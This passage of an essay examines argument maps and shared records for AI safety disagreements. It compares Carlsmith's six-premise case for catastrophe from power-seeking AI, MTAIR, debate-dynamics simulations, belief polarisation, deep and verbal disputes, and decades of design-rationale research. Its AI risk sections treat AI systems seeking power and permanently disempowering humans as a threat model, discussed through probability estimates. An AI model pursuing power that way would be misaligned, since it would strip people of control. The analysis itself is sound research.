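| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | none given | 70% | 98% | 98% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | | 2% | 2% | 0.00002% | 65% |

The twelve overall estimates range from Thorstad's 0.00002% to over 77% from Nate Soares, who works on alignment, a difference of nearly four million times. Thorstad's estimate differs from the others mostly because of his answers on premises 3 and 5, which match his written objections. He wanted a better argument that AI systems would tend to seek power at all, and he doubted that humans would lose power permanently.

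Wallace and the engineer both reached an overall estimate of 2%, but they agree on little else. Wallace doubted that anyone would be able to build such systems by 2070, while the engineer expected warnings and corrections to prevent large failures. If the first premise turned out to be true, as the short timelines of late 2026 suggest it soon may, and their other answers stayed the same, Wallace's estimate would rise to about 17% before counting the sixth premise, while the engineer's would rise only to about 2.5%. A record of cruxes ought to include this kind of difference, which their overall estimates alone would not show.

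The comparison has limits. Carlsmith warns that his premises are imprecise enough for two people to have different things in mind when they answer. The reviewers' spreadsheet marks one answer, far below 0.1% on the last premise, as a possible misreading. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but his note gives no new figures for the individual premises, so readers can't tell which premises he had reconsidered.

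### Does multiplying premises mislead?

The formula is a basic rule of probability, and it holds however strongly the premises are correlated, provided each probability assumes the earlier premises are true. Critics doubt that people can estimate such probabilities, and Yudkowsky calls the error they make when they fail to the "multiple stage fallacy". Carlsmith discusses three versions of this worry.

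People may not adjust their estimates enough as they move down the list. Suppose two premises are each 50% likely on their own but are always true or false together. The chance that both are true is 50%, because the second is certain once the first is given. Someone who leaves the second at 50% will multiply the two and get 25%.

The number of premises may also affect the answer. People hesitate to give very high probabilities, so every extra premise tends to lower the product. Someone who never gives a premise more than 80% will end up with at most 11% after ten premises, however good the evidence is.

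Finally, the conclusion may be true even if a premise is false. Someone could put a dangerous system into use by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive.

Carlsmith accepts the last point and treats his figure as a lower bound for catastrophes of this type, though he would be much less worried if one of the premises proved false. He replies to the others that an argument with very few premises can hide steps that also have to be true, and that a bias in one method doesn't make another method better. He added an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises and in terms of things going well, so that readers could see whether their answers changed.

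These replies defend multiplying well as a method, but they can't show that anyone's particular numbers are free of the bias. Kokotajlo shared the worry about multiple stages, and he put the overall risk at 65% even though his six answers multiply to about 44%. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, thought 5% much too low. He would not use the six premises as they stood, and thought the argument should instead treat survival as the outcome that needs many things to go right. For him the choice of premises was part of the disagreement, which a record with only one set of premises can't represent.

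### Putting numbers on a map

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project tried to combine a broad map with probabilities. Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander led the team, which Cottier and Rice also joined. The team introduced its map in 2021 as an extension of Cottier and Shah's diagram. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), the summary report, describes how the team chose the map's content by reviewing the literature and talking with experts. The map covers analogies for AI, routes to human-level systems, takeoff, the goals that AI systems might acquire in training, safety research and kinds of failure.

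An arrow in MTAIR has a more exact meaning than in the earlier diagram. It runs from A to B if learning about A would change one's probability for B. For example, whether advanced AI will be an agent affects how likely it is to try to improve itself, which affects the chance of a very fast takeoff and, further along, of catastrophe. Such a map can produce forecasts, but its arrows don't show the arguments. One outsider wanted links with labels like "these two claims are inconsistent". A team member agreed that this would be valuable, but said they also needed to know what each argument implied about dates. Without choosing some tool, he added, "we could spend the entire time until ASI [artificial superintelligence] debating preliminaries". The team chose Analytica, a modelling program whose free version could not edit the full map.

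The team planned to collect probabilities from experts and run them through the map. The numerical model in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* is narrower. It has about 150 parts, but its detailed account of how catastrophe might happen comes from Carlsmith's premises. Users can move sliders, compare their estimates with those of his reviewers, and give weight to rougher considerations such as historical analogies. The team had some reason to expect this to help, because they had seen a shared model lead 20 of 22 organisations to back one plan for old oil platforms off the Californian coast. But those organisations had a practical decision to make, which people arguing about AI risk often don't.

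The model gives 9.15% as the reviewers' median, close to the figure of about 9% from multiplying the median answers to each premise. The median of the twelve overall estimates is less than 3%, so "the reviewers' view" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies which figure is meant.

The team also found that uncertainty about the inputs can make the risk look smaller. When they replaced Carlsmith's single numbers with wider and wider ranges, the median result fell from 5% to about 0.75%. For example, if two independent inputs are each equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, their product is 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 or 0.81. Its median is only 0.09, but its mean is 0.25, the same as if both inputs were 0.5. The overall probability depends on the mean, which hardly moved in the team's model. If one instead lists six things that must all go right to avoid catastrophe, the same uncertainty makes catastrophe look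 more likely. The team treated errors in the six inputs as independent, though they doubted this. If someone who is too optimistic about one premise tends to be too optimistic about the next, the mean will be higher than the model's.

### Matching other people's claims

By 2023 the case for AI risk had so many versions that readers needed help comparing them. AI Impacts' *A mapping of claims about AI risk* is a spreadsheet that matches claims from 14 sources published between 2008 and 2023, including Ngo's list and Carlsmith's report. It would help anyone counting repeated arguments. AI Impacts warns that the matched claims are closely related rather than identical, and that a step in one author's argument may be matched with an item from another's list of problems. The spreadsheet also doesn't show which claims support or attack others. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from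 AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) includes a smaller table that matches its own claims with Carlsmith's premises.

The newest attempt is a personal project that its maker began at AFFINE, a 2026 programme. The project's web page, *Arguments Map*, describes a map of AI risk arguments, their assumptions and their sources. The map is meant to help people work out where they stand. Its maker aims to be as unbiased as possible, but calls it "utterly ridiculous" not to see AI as a threat. So far the map is in Obsidian, a note-taking program, and is not public. The page marks the project as active, but the sections on its future and how to contribute are still placeholders.

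### Nine attempts compared

| Attempt | After it first appeared | Does it record named people's positions? |
|---|---|---|
| Horn's charts, 1998 | Others rebuilt them online in 2007 | Yes, from publications |
| Ngo's list, 2019 | One-off | No |
| Cottier and Shah's diagram, 2019 | One-off, later a basis for MTAIR | No |
| Rice's list, undated | Unfinished | In passing |
| Cartography project, 2020 | Reading list only | No |
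| Carlsmith's premises, 2021 | New overall estimate in 2022, reviews added until October 2023 | Yes, from the reviewers |
| MTAIR, 2021 | Report in 2022, then the numerical model | Yes, in the numerical model |
| AI Impacts' spreadsheet, 2023 | One-off | Yes, by publication |
| *Arguments Map*, 2026 | Not yet public | Not yet public |

Four of the nine maps were one-off snapshots, if Horn's charts count as one despite later reappearing online. Three are unfinished or never produced a public map. The other two, Carlsmith's premises and MTAIR, were expanded for a while after publication, and the latest dated addition to either is from October 2023. Four of the nine systematically record named people's positions, though MTAIR took most of its numbers from Carlsmith's reviewers. Only Carlsmith's project had the disputants themselves state their position on each claim.

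His premises also have the clearest record of later use. MTAIR, the AI Impacts spreadsheet and the 2023 evidence review all use them, and a wiki of AI safety cruxes restates them in *Carlsmith's Six-Premise Argument*. A reviewer could answer him with six numbers, one for each premise, but could not easily do the same for Horn's 801 arguments. Carlsmith also had a large grantmaker to recruit his reviewers, so the small number of premises may not be the only reason for their later use. Unlike IBIS, none of the notations described here has a way to mark a point as settled.

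## Should shared arguments bring reasonable people closer, even in theory?

It is hard to tell whether any of these maps brought opponents closer together, partly because so few of the disputants used them. But suppose everyone in a dispute read the same complete map, remembered every argument and reasoned without mistakes. Philosophers and psychologists who have modelled such ideal reasoners found that their views can move apart as well as converge.

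### Arguments as constraints

The philosopher Gregor Betz simulated debates on a computer in *Debate Dynamics* (2013). In his models, a position assigns true or false to every claim under discussion. An argument rules out any position that accepts all its premises and rejects its conclusion. Take three claims:

- A: Users can remove the model's safeguards.
- B: Without its safeguards, the model would give malicious users much more help than they can get already.
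- C: Publishing the model's weights would add serious risk.

Three claims, each of which can be accepted or rejected, allow eight positions. The argument "A and B, therefore C" rules out only one of them, accepting A and B while rejecting C. Someone who rejects A can still accept or reject C.

Betz measures how far the arguments have narrowed people's options with a quantity called inferential density. Kopecky (2025), in *Polarisation, diversity, and dialectical structures*, a dissertation that Betz supervised, gives the formula:

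D = (n − log₂ σ) / n

Here n is the number of claims and σ is the number of positions that remain. With three claims and seven positions, D = (3 − 2.807) / 3, or about 0.064. Density is 0 before anyone has made an argument and 1 when a single position remains. Going from 0 to 1 in this example would take seven two-premise arguments, each ruling out a different position.

According to *Inferential density*, a guide to Kopecky's software, some arguments add nothing. "A and not C, therefore not B" sounds new, but it rules out the same position as before, so density stays at 0.064. Checking whether density changes is a stricter test of novelty than asking whether an argument sounds different.

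With twenty claims and a density of 0.4, a person can on average still decide 12 claims freely before the arguments fix the rest. At a density of 0.8 they can decide four, which leaves 16 of more than a million possible positions. Real maps may be far less dense. Carlsmith's case for AI catastrophe, treated as one argument with six premises and a conclusion, rules out one of 128 positions, so its density is about 0.002. His reviewers could all accept the reasoning and still disagree about any of the premises.

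### Agreement can fall before it rises

When an argument rules out someone's position in these models, they move to the remaining position that requires the fewest changes. Suppose Lena accepts A and B but rejects C, while Omar accepts all three, so they disagree about one claim. Lena then hears the argument "A and B, therefore C" and has to change something. If she accepts C, she and Omar agree completely. If she gives up A or B instead, they disagree about two claims. Each of the three moves takes one change, so if she picks at random, she is more likely to move further from Omar than to agree with him.

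Something similar happened in Betz's simplest simulations, in which people had no background knowledge and the arguments were random. Among pairs who agreed on more than 80% of the claims when density was 0.4, average agreement fell until density reached between 0.5 and 0.6, and only later began to rise.

The recovery depended on how the surviving positions were related. In some debates they formed separate islands, and nobody could move between islands by changing one belief at a time. Two people on the same island came together quickly as it shrank, and average agreement among the pairs in these debates was well above 95% by a density of 0.8. Where the positions stayed connected, agreement did not catch up until a density of at least 0.9. Everyone agrees at a density of 1 by definition, so we can infer little from this about debates that stop earlier.

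Whether shared arguments bring people closer also depends on how they argue. Kopecky (2023), in *Argumentation-induced rational issue polarisation*, simulated groups of twelve who remembered every argument and always took it into account. When they started with random beliefs, arguing sorted them into camps that grew more alike internally and further apart from each other. The effect was strong when people argued from premises they accepted themselves, and much weaker when they argued from premises their opponents accepted. In groups that began as three opposed camps, arguing from opponents' premises removed much of the division. People who only built up support for their own views often stayed divided until the arguments left them almost no choice about what to believe. A map could encourage people to argue from their opponents' premises by showing which premises each side already accepts.

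Agreement is also worth little if people agree on something false. Handfield, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate*, adapted Betz's framework to track accuracy in two-person debates, with one position picked at random to be the truth. As long as no argument rules out that position, the pair tend to get closer to it, and if their arguments eliminate every other position, both end up holding it. They do best when at least one of them keeps pointing out that someone's own beliefs imply a conclusion that person rejects.

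Handfield and colleagues then let people sometimes accept bad arguments. Suppose all three claims about the weights are true, but someone adds "A and B, therefore not C". This rules out the true combination of claims, and with both arguments in force, nobody can accept A and B together. More arguments can then move people further from the truth, and in long debates gentler strategies beat the most argumentative one. Arguments in this model are permanent, but a real record could do better if it had a curator, someone responsible for its entries, who could withdraw the faulty argument.

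In the model, people also have a reason to avoid debate. Each person's payoff is w × v − d, where v is the number of true beliefs they end up with, d is the number of times they changed their mind about a claim, and w is the number of such changes they would accept in exchange for one true belief. Each would like the other to do the hard work of exploring alternatives. In some cases, pairs who care more about truth settle into strategies that find less of it. A finished map might reduce the number of changes needed, because someone who reads all the arguments at once can go straight to the nearest surviving position, which never takes more changes than responding to the same arguments one by one.

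These models make the strong assumption that everyone sees every argument, treats it as binding and means the same thing by each claim. Few arguments in AI safety are conclusive enough to be binding, and much of the disagreement is about how far a piece of evidence should shift a probability.

### When the same evidence drives people apart

Suppose an AI lab delays its next model. Lena and Omar each start with a probability of 0.5 that the lab has made a breakthrough. Lena thinks the lab hides its advances, so she considers a delay twice as likely if there has been a breakthrough (0.8) as if there hasn't (0.4). Omar thinks the lab releases its advances as soon as it can, so he considers a delay half as likely if there has been a breakthrough (0.3 against 0.6). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, gives:

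- Lena: (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.67
- Omar: (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.33

Lena and Omar learned the same fact and made no mistake, but their estimates moved apart. If the lab announces two more delays and they treat each as independent evidence, Lena will reach 0.89 and Omar 0.11.

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, worked out when this can happen. Evidence makes someone more confident in a claim if their likelihood ratio is above 1, and less confident if it is below 1. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Lena's ratio is 2 and Omar's is 0.5.

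If the evidence depends only on whether the claim is true, and two people agree on how it depends on that, they have the same ratio and must move their beliefs in the same direction. But a third factor can also affect the evidence. Lena and Omar could agree on all four probabilities and differ only about whether the lab is secretive. Jern and colleagues give the example of two people who glance at an unfinished chess game and agree that white is winning. They draw opposite conclusions about which player is stronger because they disagree about who is playing white.

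The same reasoning applies to a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and the other that it doesn't. Their views moved further apart, which the psychologists who ran the experiment put down to bias. *Bayesian Belief Polarization* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2009) shows that this could be rational for people who suspect that researchers tend to find what they expect, and who think most researchers disagree with them. A supporter would then discount the unfavourable study, since such researchers would report that result anyway, and take the favourable one more seriously. This doesn't show that the participants reasoned that way. Jern and colleagues also found such divergence relatively common in the probability models they simulated, but that isn't an estimate of how often it happens among people.

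This defence has a limit, which bears on the predictable polarisation that Dorst (2023) discusses. On the usual assumptions about probability, rational people can't expect evidence to move them in a particular direction on average. Before the lab makes any announcement, Lena gives a delay a probability of 0.6. Her confidence in the claim will go to 0.67 if the delay happens and to 0.25 if it doesn't. The weighted average is 0.5, which is her confidence now. Someone who can tell before opening a map that they will come away more confident should either be more confident already or read the map more carefully.

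The maker of an ordinary argument map would have to take sides on the delay, because Lena would draw it as a reason to believe in the breakthrough and Omar would draw it as an objection. MTAIR's arrows avoid this problem because they don't have to show whether a probability would go up or down. A fuller entry would make the lab's secrecy a separate claim and list the four probabilities. Lena and Omar could then see that they should be arguing about secrecy, and could look at the lab's past releases. If they both decided secrecy was as likely as not, the delay would hardly matter, because it would raise the probability of a breakthrough only to 0.52.

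Differences of this kind may help explain why some forecasters still disagreed widely about AI risk after long discussion. But people can't always say which of their other beliefs shape how they read the evidence, and a map can't include a claim that nobody has put into words.

### Disagreements with too little in common

Lena and Omar can make progress because both accept the lab's past behaviour as evidence. In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, the philosopher Fogelin (1985) considered people who lack such common ground. He thought argument depends on shared beliefs, shared preferences and shared ways of settling disputes. For example, if two baseball fans disagree about who hit more triples last year, they can look it up, because both trust the record book.

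Fogelin calls a disagreement deep when it comes from a clash of framework propositions, the basic commitments that guide an argument while staying in the background. His main example is the dispute over affirmative action quotas, where opponents assume that only individuals can have moral claims and supporters assume that social groups can too. Both sides may accept the same history and statistics. Fogelin concluded that argument in such cases is impossible, not just inconclusive. People can still try to persuade one another, but they have no shared grounds to appeal to.

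Fogelin also anticipated the obvious case for a map, that people could state their framework propositions and debate them directly. He replied that anyone who tries this will find "a whole system of mutually supporting propositions", along with models and styles of thinking. On a map, this might look like one side rejecting a claim, the reasons for it, and the reasons for those reasons, at every level.

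*Deep Disagreement and Informal logic* (Lugg, 1986) replies that people on both sides of the abortion and quota debates plainly do argue, some of them very well. Lugg thought Fogelin had things the wrong way round, because people produce common ground by arguing. They can bring out hidden weaknesses in their opponents' view or hidden strengths in their own, and sometimes negotiate a position both sides can accept for a while. He saw no way to resolve the quota dispute at the time, but thought people might later find arguments that didn't depend on whether groups have rights.

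Other replies question what would count as a resolution. Richard Feldman's *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking* (2005) argues that deep disagreements can be resolved rationally, including by both people suspending judgement. Larry Wright and a colleague distinguish the claim that argument can't resolve some disputes from the more radical claim that nothing rational can. Someone could accept the first claim and still think that new experience might change a reasonable person's mind.

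Lugg argues convincingly that argument remains possible, but he doesn't guarantee that it will work. Fogelin did not think deep disagreements were common. Most disputes in AI safety don't look like his examples, and even Yudkowsky and Christiano found something to bet on. Yudkowsky's dispute with Ngo comes closer, because they disagreed about whether an abstract account of self-improvement is a good guide to real systems, and so about what counts as a good reason. A map of such a dispute could mark every argument that relies on the disputed principle. People could then follow Lugg's advice and look for arguments that don't need it.

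### Disagreements about words

What seems to be a deep disagreement between people who accept all the same facts may only be a difference in how they use a word. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), calls a dispute over a sentence verbal if it arises wholly because the people involved disagree about what some expression in it means. In his first example, taken from William James, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and people argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if the phrase means being in front of it, then at its side, then behind it.

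Chalmers's test for a verbal dispute is to stop using the disputed word and see whether any disagreement remains. Suppose Lena expects AGI by 2028 and Omar not before 2035. Without the term, they might find that they both expect AI to do most office work by 2028 and to run a laboratory by 2035, which would leave them nothing to argue about. The dispute over "slow takeoff" was only partly verbal by this test, because Christiano and Yudkowsky still disagreed after Christiano replaced the phrase with a forecast about world output.

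A map could apply the test routinely by attaching a definition to each claim and splitting the claim in two when people mean different things by it. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, says that the right response to a merely verbal dispute would be to declare it over. A record needs to mark points as settled, and verbal disputes may be among the easiest to settle.

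But a curator couldn't permanently label a sentence "merely verbal." Chalmers points out that two people can have a verbal dispute over a sentence while another two have a real dispute over the same sentence, depending on what else they agree about. Definitions can also have practical consequences. If a contract or law takes effect once a company has built AGI, people have good reason to argue about what counts as AGI.

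### When a record should help

In principle, a shared record of arguments is most likely to bring people closer on a factual question whose terms they define in the same way. They also need to agree roughly on how strong the evidence is, or at least on which further claims its strength depends on. The record should be fairly complete, since a few sound arguments alone can increase disagreement, and someone has to be able to remove bad arguments. One question that could meet these conditions is how much a particular open-weight model helps malicious users. People can choose the tasks, agree beforehand on what each result would mean, and then run the tests.

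The question of whether to publish the model is harder, because the people who would gain from publication may not be the ones who would bear the risk. *Ill-informed Consensus or Truthful Disagreement?* models groups whose members have conflicting interests. In such a group, everyone can prefer the same option only if some members are mistaken about how well it serves them. An accurate record could reduce agreement by correcting those mistakes.

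## What did decades of recording design decisions show?

Unlike the reasoners in those models, engineers forget arguments. Since the 1980s, some companies have tried to make up for this by keeping a design rationale, a record of the questions a team faced, the options it considered and the reasons for its choice. Working groups have tried no other kind of structured argument record for as long.

Recording design decisions was mainly meant to keep later teams from reopening settled questions without a good reason. Suppose a hospital's software team keeps all appointments on one central server because two clinics once booked the same scanner for the same hour. Four years later, a new team finds the server slow and wants to give each clinic its own copy of the calendar. If nobody wrote down the reason for the central server, the new team will either repeat the old argument or make the change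 and run into double bookings again. If the reason was recorded, they can start by asking whether it still applies.

Supporters also expected that recording the reasons would improve the design itself. Fischer and colleagues, who had built several prototype systems, listed "critical reflection during design" as a benefit, along with easier maintenance, redesign and reuse. But they had met fundamental obstacles in their own work, and concluded that argumentation "does not naturally serve design".

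### Do designers look for reasons?

A record of reasons only helps people who want to know them, and early studies seemed to disagree about whether designers do. Herbsleb and Kuwana (1993), in *Preserving Knowledge in Design Projects*, analysed the questions that software designers asked one another in real meetings at three organisations. Most were about what the software was supposed to do, and the designers seldom asked why somebody had made a decision.

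A year later, Stefik and co-workers published a study of people who design heating, ventilation and air-conditioning systems. They interviewed designers and other users of design documents, and watched them write and read these documents on realistic projects. These people frequently opened a document to find out why a decision had been made, but often the reason wasn't there.

The two results may be compatible. People in a meeting often already know the reasons for a decision because they were there when the team made it, while someone with only a document has nobody to ask. A newcomer to AI safety is more like the heating engineer, because she can read an essay from 2018 but was not part of the conversations that led to it.

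Designers also say they value reasons. In *A Survey of Architecture Design Rationale* (2006), Tang and colleagues analysed answers from 81 practitioners who design the overall structure of software. The respondents thought it important to document their reasons and often used such reasons when choosing between designs, but reported barriers to writing them down. It is easy to approve of documentation in a survey, so what people did when they had the tools is better evidence.

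### Records in daily use

*Report on a Development Project Use of an Issue-Based Information System* (Burgess Yakemovic and Conklin, 1990) describes an early trial at NCR, a maker of cash registers and computers, where a commercial software team recorded its deliberations in IBIS form. The team used indented text, much like the list of arguments about model weights, so it could start without special software. The reported benefits included more productive meetings and earlier detection of design errors.

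Burgess Yakemovic worked at NCR, and Conklin had helped create gIBIS, a graphical program for making IBIS maps. They knew the project well but had reason to want it to succeed. There was also no similar team working without IBIS for comparison. Buckingham Shum and colleagues, including Conklin, later wrote of the "limited success" of gIBIS in an industrial case study.

The longest recorded use was at Southern California Edison, an electricity company. About 50 people in its Environmental Affairs division used QuestMap, the commercial successor to gIBIS, for ten years. They combined it with Dialogue Mapping, in which a facilitator draws the questions, answers and arguments on a shared display during the meeting. CogNexus Institute's *Articles & Research by Jeff Conklin* summarises the case. Some of QuestMap's features were powerful but hard for newcomers to learn, and Conklin notes that such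 features often cause new collaboration software to fail.

The division presumably benefited from QuestMap, since it kept using the difficult program for ten years. But Conklin, who wrote the case study, had launched QuestMap with colleagues and founded the institute that promotes Dialogue Mapping. Continued use also doesn't show that the division made better decisions or stopped reopening old ones. Buckingham Shum and colleagues say QuestMap led to only "a few isolated cases" of extended industrial use, and the program is no longer on sale.

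The same group later developed Compendium, which kept QuestMap's version of IBIS. In Compendium, a single claim can appear in several maps, and a correction made in one shows up in all of them. The point about power that appeared twice in the list about model weights would therefore need only one entry. Compendium also has templates, which are sets of questions prepared for a familiar kind of problem. A beginner can work through the questions with a group and leave the template whenever an unexpected issue comes up.

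Buckingham Shum and colleagues illustrate Compendium with arguments about the security of a planned system, documents generated from templates, and maps that index video recordings of meetings. These examples show what the program can do when its developers use it. In *Rearchitecting a Software Platform*, Kim (2002) describes using Dialogue Mapping as a beginner, on a consulting project for TeamSphere Interactive, a small company that ran online gaming tournaments. He found the technique extremely valuable despite his inexperience, and believed that it had significantly influenced the project's direction and outcome. This is some evidence that people other than the developers can benefit, though Kim was judging his own work and could not know how the project would have gone without the technique.

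For *Lessons Learnt from Experts in Design Rationale Knowledge Capture*, Hall, Bermell-Garcia and colleagues (2017) interviewed one developer from each of four projects that built tools for recording design decisions. The interviews lasted 35 to 100 minutes. One developer had set out to capture reasons for future use and was surprised that people kept the record because it helped them follow their current discussion. Another said that when people get busy, "the first thing that goes is documentation".

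One of the four tools was DRed, an IBIS-based editor that Rolls-Royce owns and that has been in development since 2002. Its maps use ten types of item, each with up to five possible statuses. The related program designVUE has statuses such as "accepted answer", "unlikely answer" and "rejected issue", so a reader can see the current state of a question without reading all the arguments.

In one rollout of DRed, 54 aerospace designers received training. Of the 32 who replied to a later survey, 12 (38%) had used DRed. The share of all 54 who had used it could be anywhere from 22%, if none of the 22 who didn't reply had, to 63%, if all of them had. The true figure is probably nearer the lower end, because people who ignore a tool may also ignore a survey about it.

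Even so, DRed lasted. Hall and colleagues describe it as one of Rolls-Royce's key design tools, citing an account that one of DRed's developers co-wrote. A company can sustain a tool that only a minority of its designers use if those designers work on problems where the record matters. It matters for aircraft engines because they stay in service for decades and engineers have to maintain designs that other people made.

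### What happens when designers write the record

Field reports usually come from teams that had already agreed to try a method. Sutcliffe and Ryan (1997), in *Assessing the usability and efficiency of Design Rationale*, watched about twelve software designers from one company use QOC for the first time. After twenty minutes of teaching, the designers had fifteen minutes to sketch a safety device to keep a gas jet from causing an explosion. One designer wrote the options and criteria on a whiteboard while the others called out ideas.

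The designers talked about the notation more than anything else. It accounted for 31% of the segments of speech, compared with 29% for requirements such as safety and cost, 24% for alternative designs and 2% for the people who would use the device. They argued, for example, about whether "handling power failure" was an option or a criterion. Sutcliffe and Ryan attribute much of this to the method being new, which is a reasonable explanation given how little practice the designers had.

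Some of the trouble would probably have continued even after the designers got used to the method. One designer wanted to say that if the software took a year to write, it might not be worth doing for a contract of that size. The group couldn't find a way to express this and wrote down "low product" and "low development costs" as criteria instead. These left out the link between cost and contract size, and a later reader of the diagram could not recover it. The diagram also stayed general. Its main options were hardware, software, or a mixture of both, which the designers themselves thought was a bit of a cop-out.

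QOC did help in the session. Most of the designers contributed to the final diagram, and the group used it effectively to weigh trade-offs. On average, the six who gave ratings scored QOC 5 out of 7 for ease of learning, but only 3 for usefulness in their own field and 2.2 for whether their diagram contained the relevant options and criteria.

Eight months later, none of the designers had used QOC again. Of the seven who gave reasons, five said they had lacked an opportunity. They mostly worked on new versions of existing programs, where they reused old designs and seldom had to choose between new ones. No manager had encouraged them to use QOC either. But lack of opportunity was only part of the explanation, because none of the seven expected to use QOC in future, and one objection was that it took too much time for the benefit.

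Longer practice gave somewhat better results. In *Perceptions of Design Rationale*, Jørgensen and Aboulafia had 23 students with some design experience use the same approach on a task for two weeks. The students were generally able to make good use of it. According to Sutcliffe and Ryan, they found it very useful for organising and documenting their work but less useful for communication and reflection.

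*Argumentation-based Design Rationale* (Buckingham Shum and Hammond, 1994) reviewed the early research and found fairly weak evidence that the notations were usable and useful, given how much work had gone into building systems. It also found cases in which the notation drew designers into unimportant issues. The QOC grid for publishing model weights shows how this could happen, because its six open cells all looked alike. Someone filling them in could spend as long on whether staged release spreads power as on whether it helps malicious users, even if only the second question would change the decision.

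### What happens when designers are given a record

If writing the record is the hard part, an experimenter can write it and test whether readers benefit. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Design Rationale Documents*, Karsenty (1996) gave six professional designers documents describing a past mechanical design and the reasons for it. None of them had worked on the design. They asked 168 questions while studying it, and the documents answered 41% of those about rationale.

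Sutcliffe and Ryan instead describe the 41% as a share of all the designers' questions, and say the unanswered 59% included questions about how the device worked and the properties of its interfaces. If the 41% refers to all 168 questions, the designers found answers to about 69 of them in the documents, and some of the rest were questions that a record of reasons was never meant to answer. If it refers only to questions about rationale, the documents lacked answers to more than half of the questions they were mainly meant to answer. Either way, outsiders wanted to know many things that the writer of the record had not thought to include.

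*Is a Design Rationale Vital when Predicting Change Impact?* (Bratthall, Johansson and Regnell, 2000) tested whether a design rationale, a record of the reasons behind a design, helps people do their work. Seventeen participants from industry and universities were given two complex systems of the kind that control machinery in real time. They had to predict which parts of each system someone would need to alter to make a given change. On one system, participants who had the rationale were significantly faster and more often correct. On the other, the results were inconclusive.

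*Documenting Design Decision Rationale to Improve Individual and Team Design Decision Making*, by Falessi, Becker and Cantone, describes a larger experiment in which fifty master's students made design decisions after the requirements had changed, both alone and in teams. In both settings, they made significantly better decisions when they had documented reasons for the earlier ones, with no loss of efficiency.

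These results are the best support for the original promise, because the participants had to revisit old decisions in new circumstances, as the hospital's second team did. But most participants were students or were seeing the system for the first time, so they had more to gain from documentation than the people who built the system. The researchers also supplied the records, so the experiments show how useful a good record is once it exists, but not how much effort it takes to produce one under a deadline.

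That effort may be smaller than a full record would require. *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions* (2025) cites two further controlled experiments in which the value of recorded information depended on its kind and the reader's task. Falessi and a different group of co-authors ran them with 75 master's students. They estimated that a team could leave out about half of a full record by including only the kinds of information readers needed at least half the time. To do this, the team must know the readers' tasks in advance. A company that maintains engines knows them fairly well, but the reader of an AI safety record could be a student looking for a research topic or an official drafting a law.

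Such experiments are rare. Janet Burge's review, *Design rationale* (2008), lists 56 approaches to recording rationale, nearly half of them with no evaluation described. After more than thirty years of research in the field, Burge still considered it uncertain how useful the benefits were and whether they justified the effort. Published evaluations tend to come from the researchers who built the tool, and a team that quietly stopped using one is unlikely to write a paper about it. The published successes therefore probably overstate how well these tools would work for an average team.

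### Shorter records

Many software teams now use architecture decision records, which are much simpler than IBIS or QOC. Each record is a short text file that sets out one important decision, its context, its consequences and its status (proposed, accepted, deprecated or superseded). When a team changes its mind, it marks the old file as superseded and keeps it. Teams keep the files in the same system that tracks changes to the code, so programmers don't have to open a separate mapping tool. In the hospital example, one file about the scanner would have been enough to warn the second team.

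The format lacks most of the defining features of an argument map. It doesn't link each objection to the premise it attacks, and a team can record its decision without mentioning the best argument against it. The format's adoption suggests that working engineers will tolerate recording a conclusion and its main reasons, but it is weak evidence about whether they would record a whole debate.

Recent research has concentrated on how to write decision records. *One Size Fits All?* (2026) reports a controlled experiment in which 33 undergraduates compared two templates for comprehension, usability and ease of adoption. Such an experiment can help a team choose a template, but it can't show whether teams with decision records avoid old mistakes more often than teams without them. In *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026), a focus group of software architects reported using AI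 to write the records but insisted that people should judge the reasons behind the decision. AI may make the records easier to write, but a team still needs someone who knows why it chose as it did.

### A field with no manager and no product

Researchers who argue about AI safety have no common employer who could tell them to keep a record, and they don't have to choose between options in order to ship a product. Some of the findings about recording design decisions should apply to them better than others.

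The changed requirements in the experiments are similar to new evidence in research, which can undermine a premise just as a new requirement can undermine a design. If someone developed safeguards that users could not remove from a published model, people could use a record of which conclusions depend on safeguards being removable to see what to reconsider, including conclusions in papers whose authors had stopped following the subject. The results from Bratthall and Falessi give some reason to think that people would do this better with the reasons in front of them. The benefit might be smaller than for software, where it is usually clear whether a requirement has changed, because people could argue for a long time about whether the new safeguards really are impossible to remove.

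Karsenty's result is also a warning for AI safety. His readers were professionals looking at a single finished design, and they still could not find answers to many of their questions in the documents. Anyone who builds a record for AI safety should expect newcomers to ask about things specialists consider too obvious to write down. Cottier and Shah left out premises they thought the field already accepted, which are the ones a newcomer is most likely to be missing.

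The benefits that teams noticed during meetings will be harder to reproduce in AI safety. A facilitator could have helped Christiano and Yudkowsky find out where they differed in 2021, but much of the debate takes place in essays published months or years apart. At Southern California Edison, people who used the maps between meetings were still colleagues who would meet again. The nearest equivalent would be a series of workshops or a long-running research group, where the case for live mapping is much better than it is for the field at large.

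The biggest difference between design decisions in a company and questions in research is what "settled" means. In a company, someone with authority picks an option, and the question is closed even if half the engineers think the choice was wrong. Reopening it costs money, so fewer reopenings are a sign that the record is working. In research, no one can close a question for everybody, and researchers sometimes make progress by reopening one that most people thought was closed. A research record should therefore aim for better reopenings, in which the person knows why others considered the question settled and brings something new.

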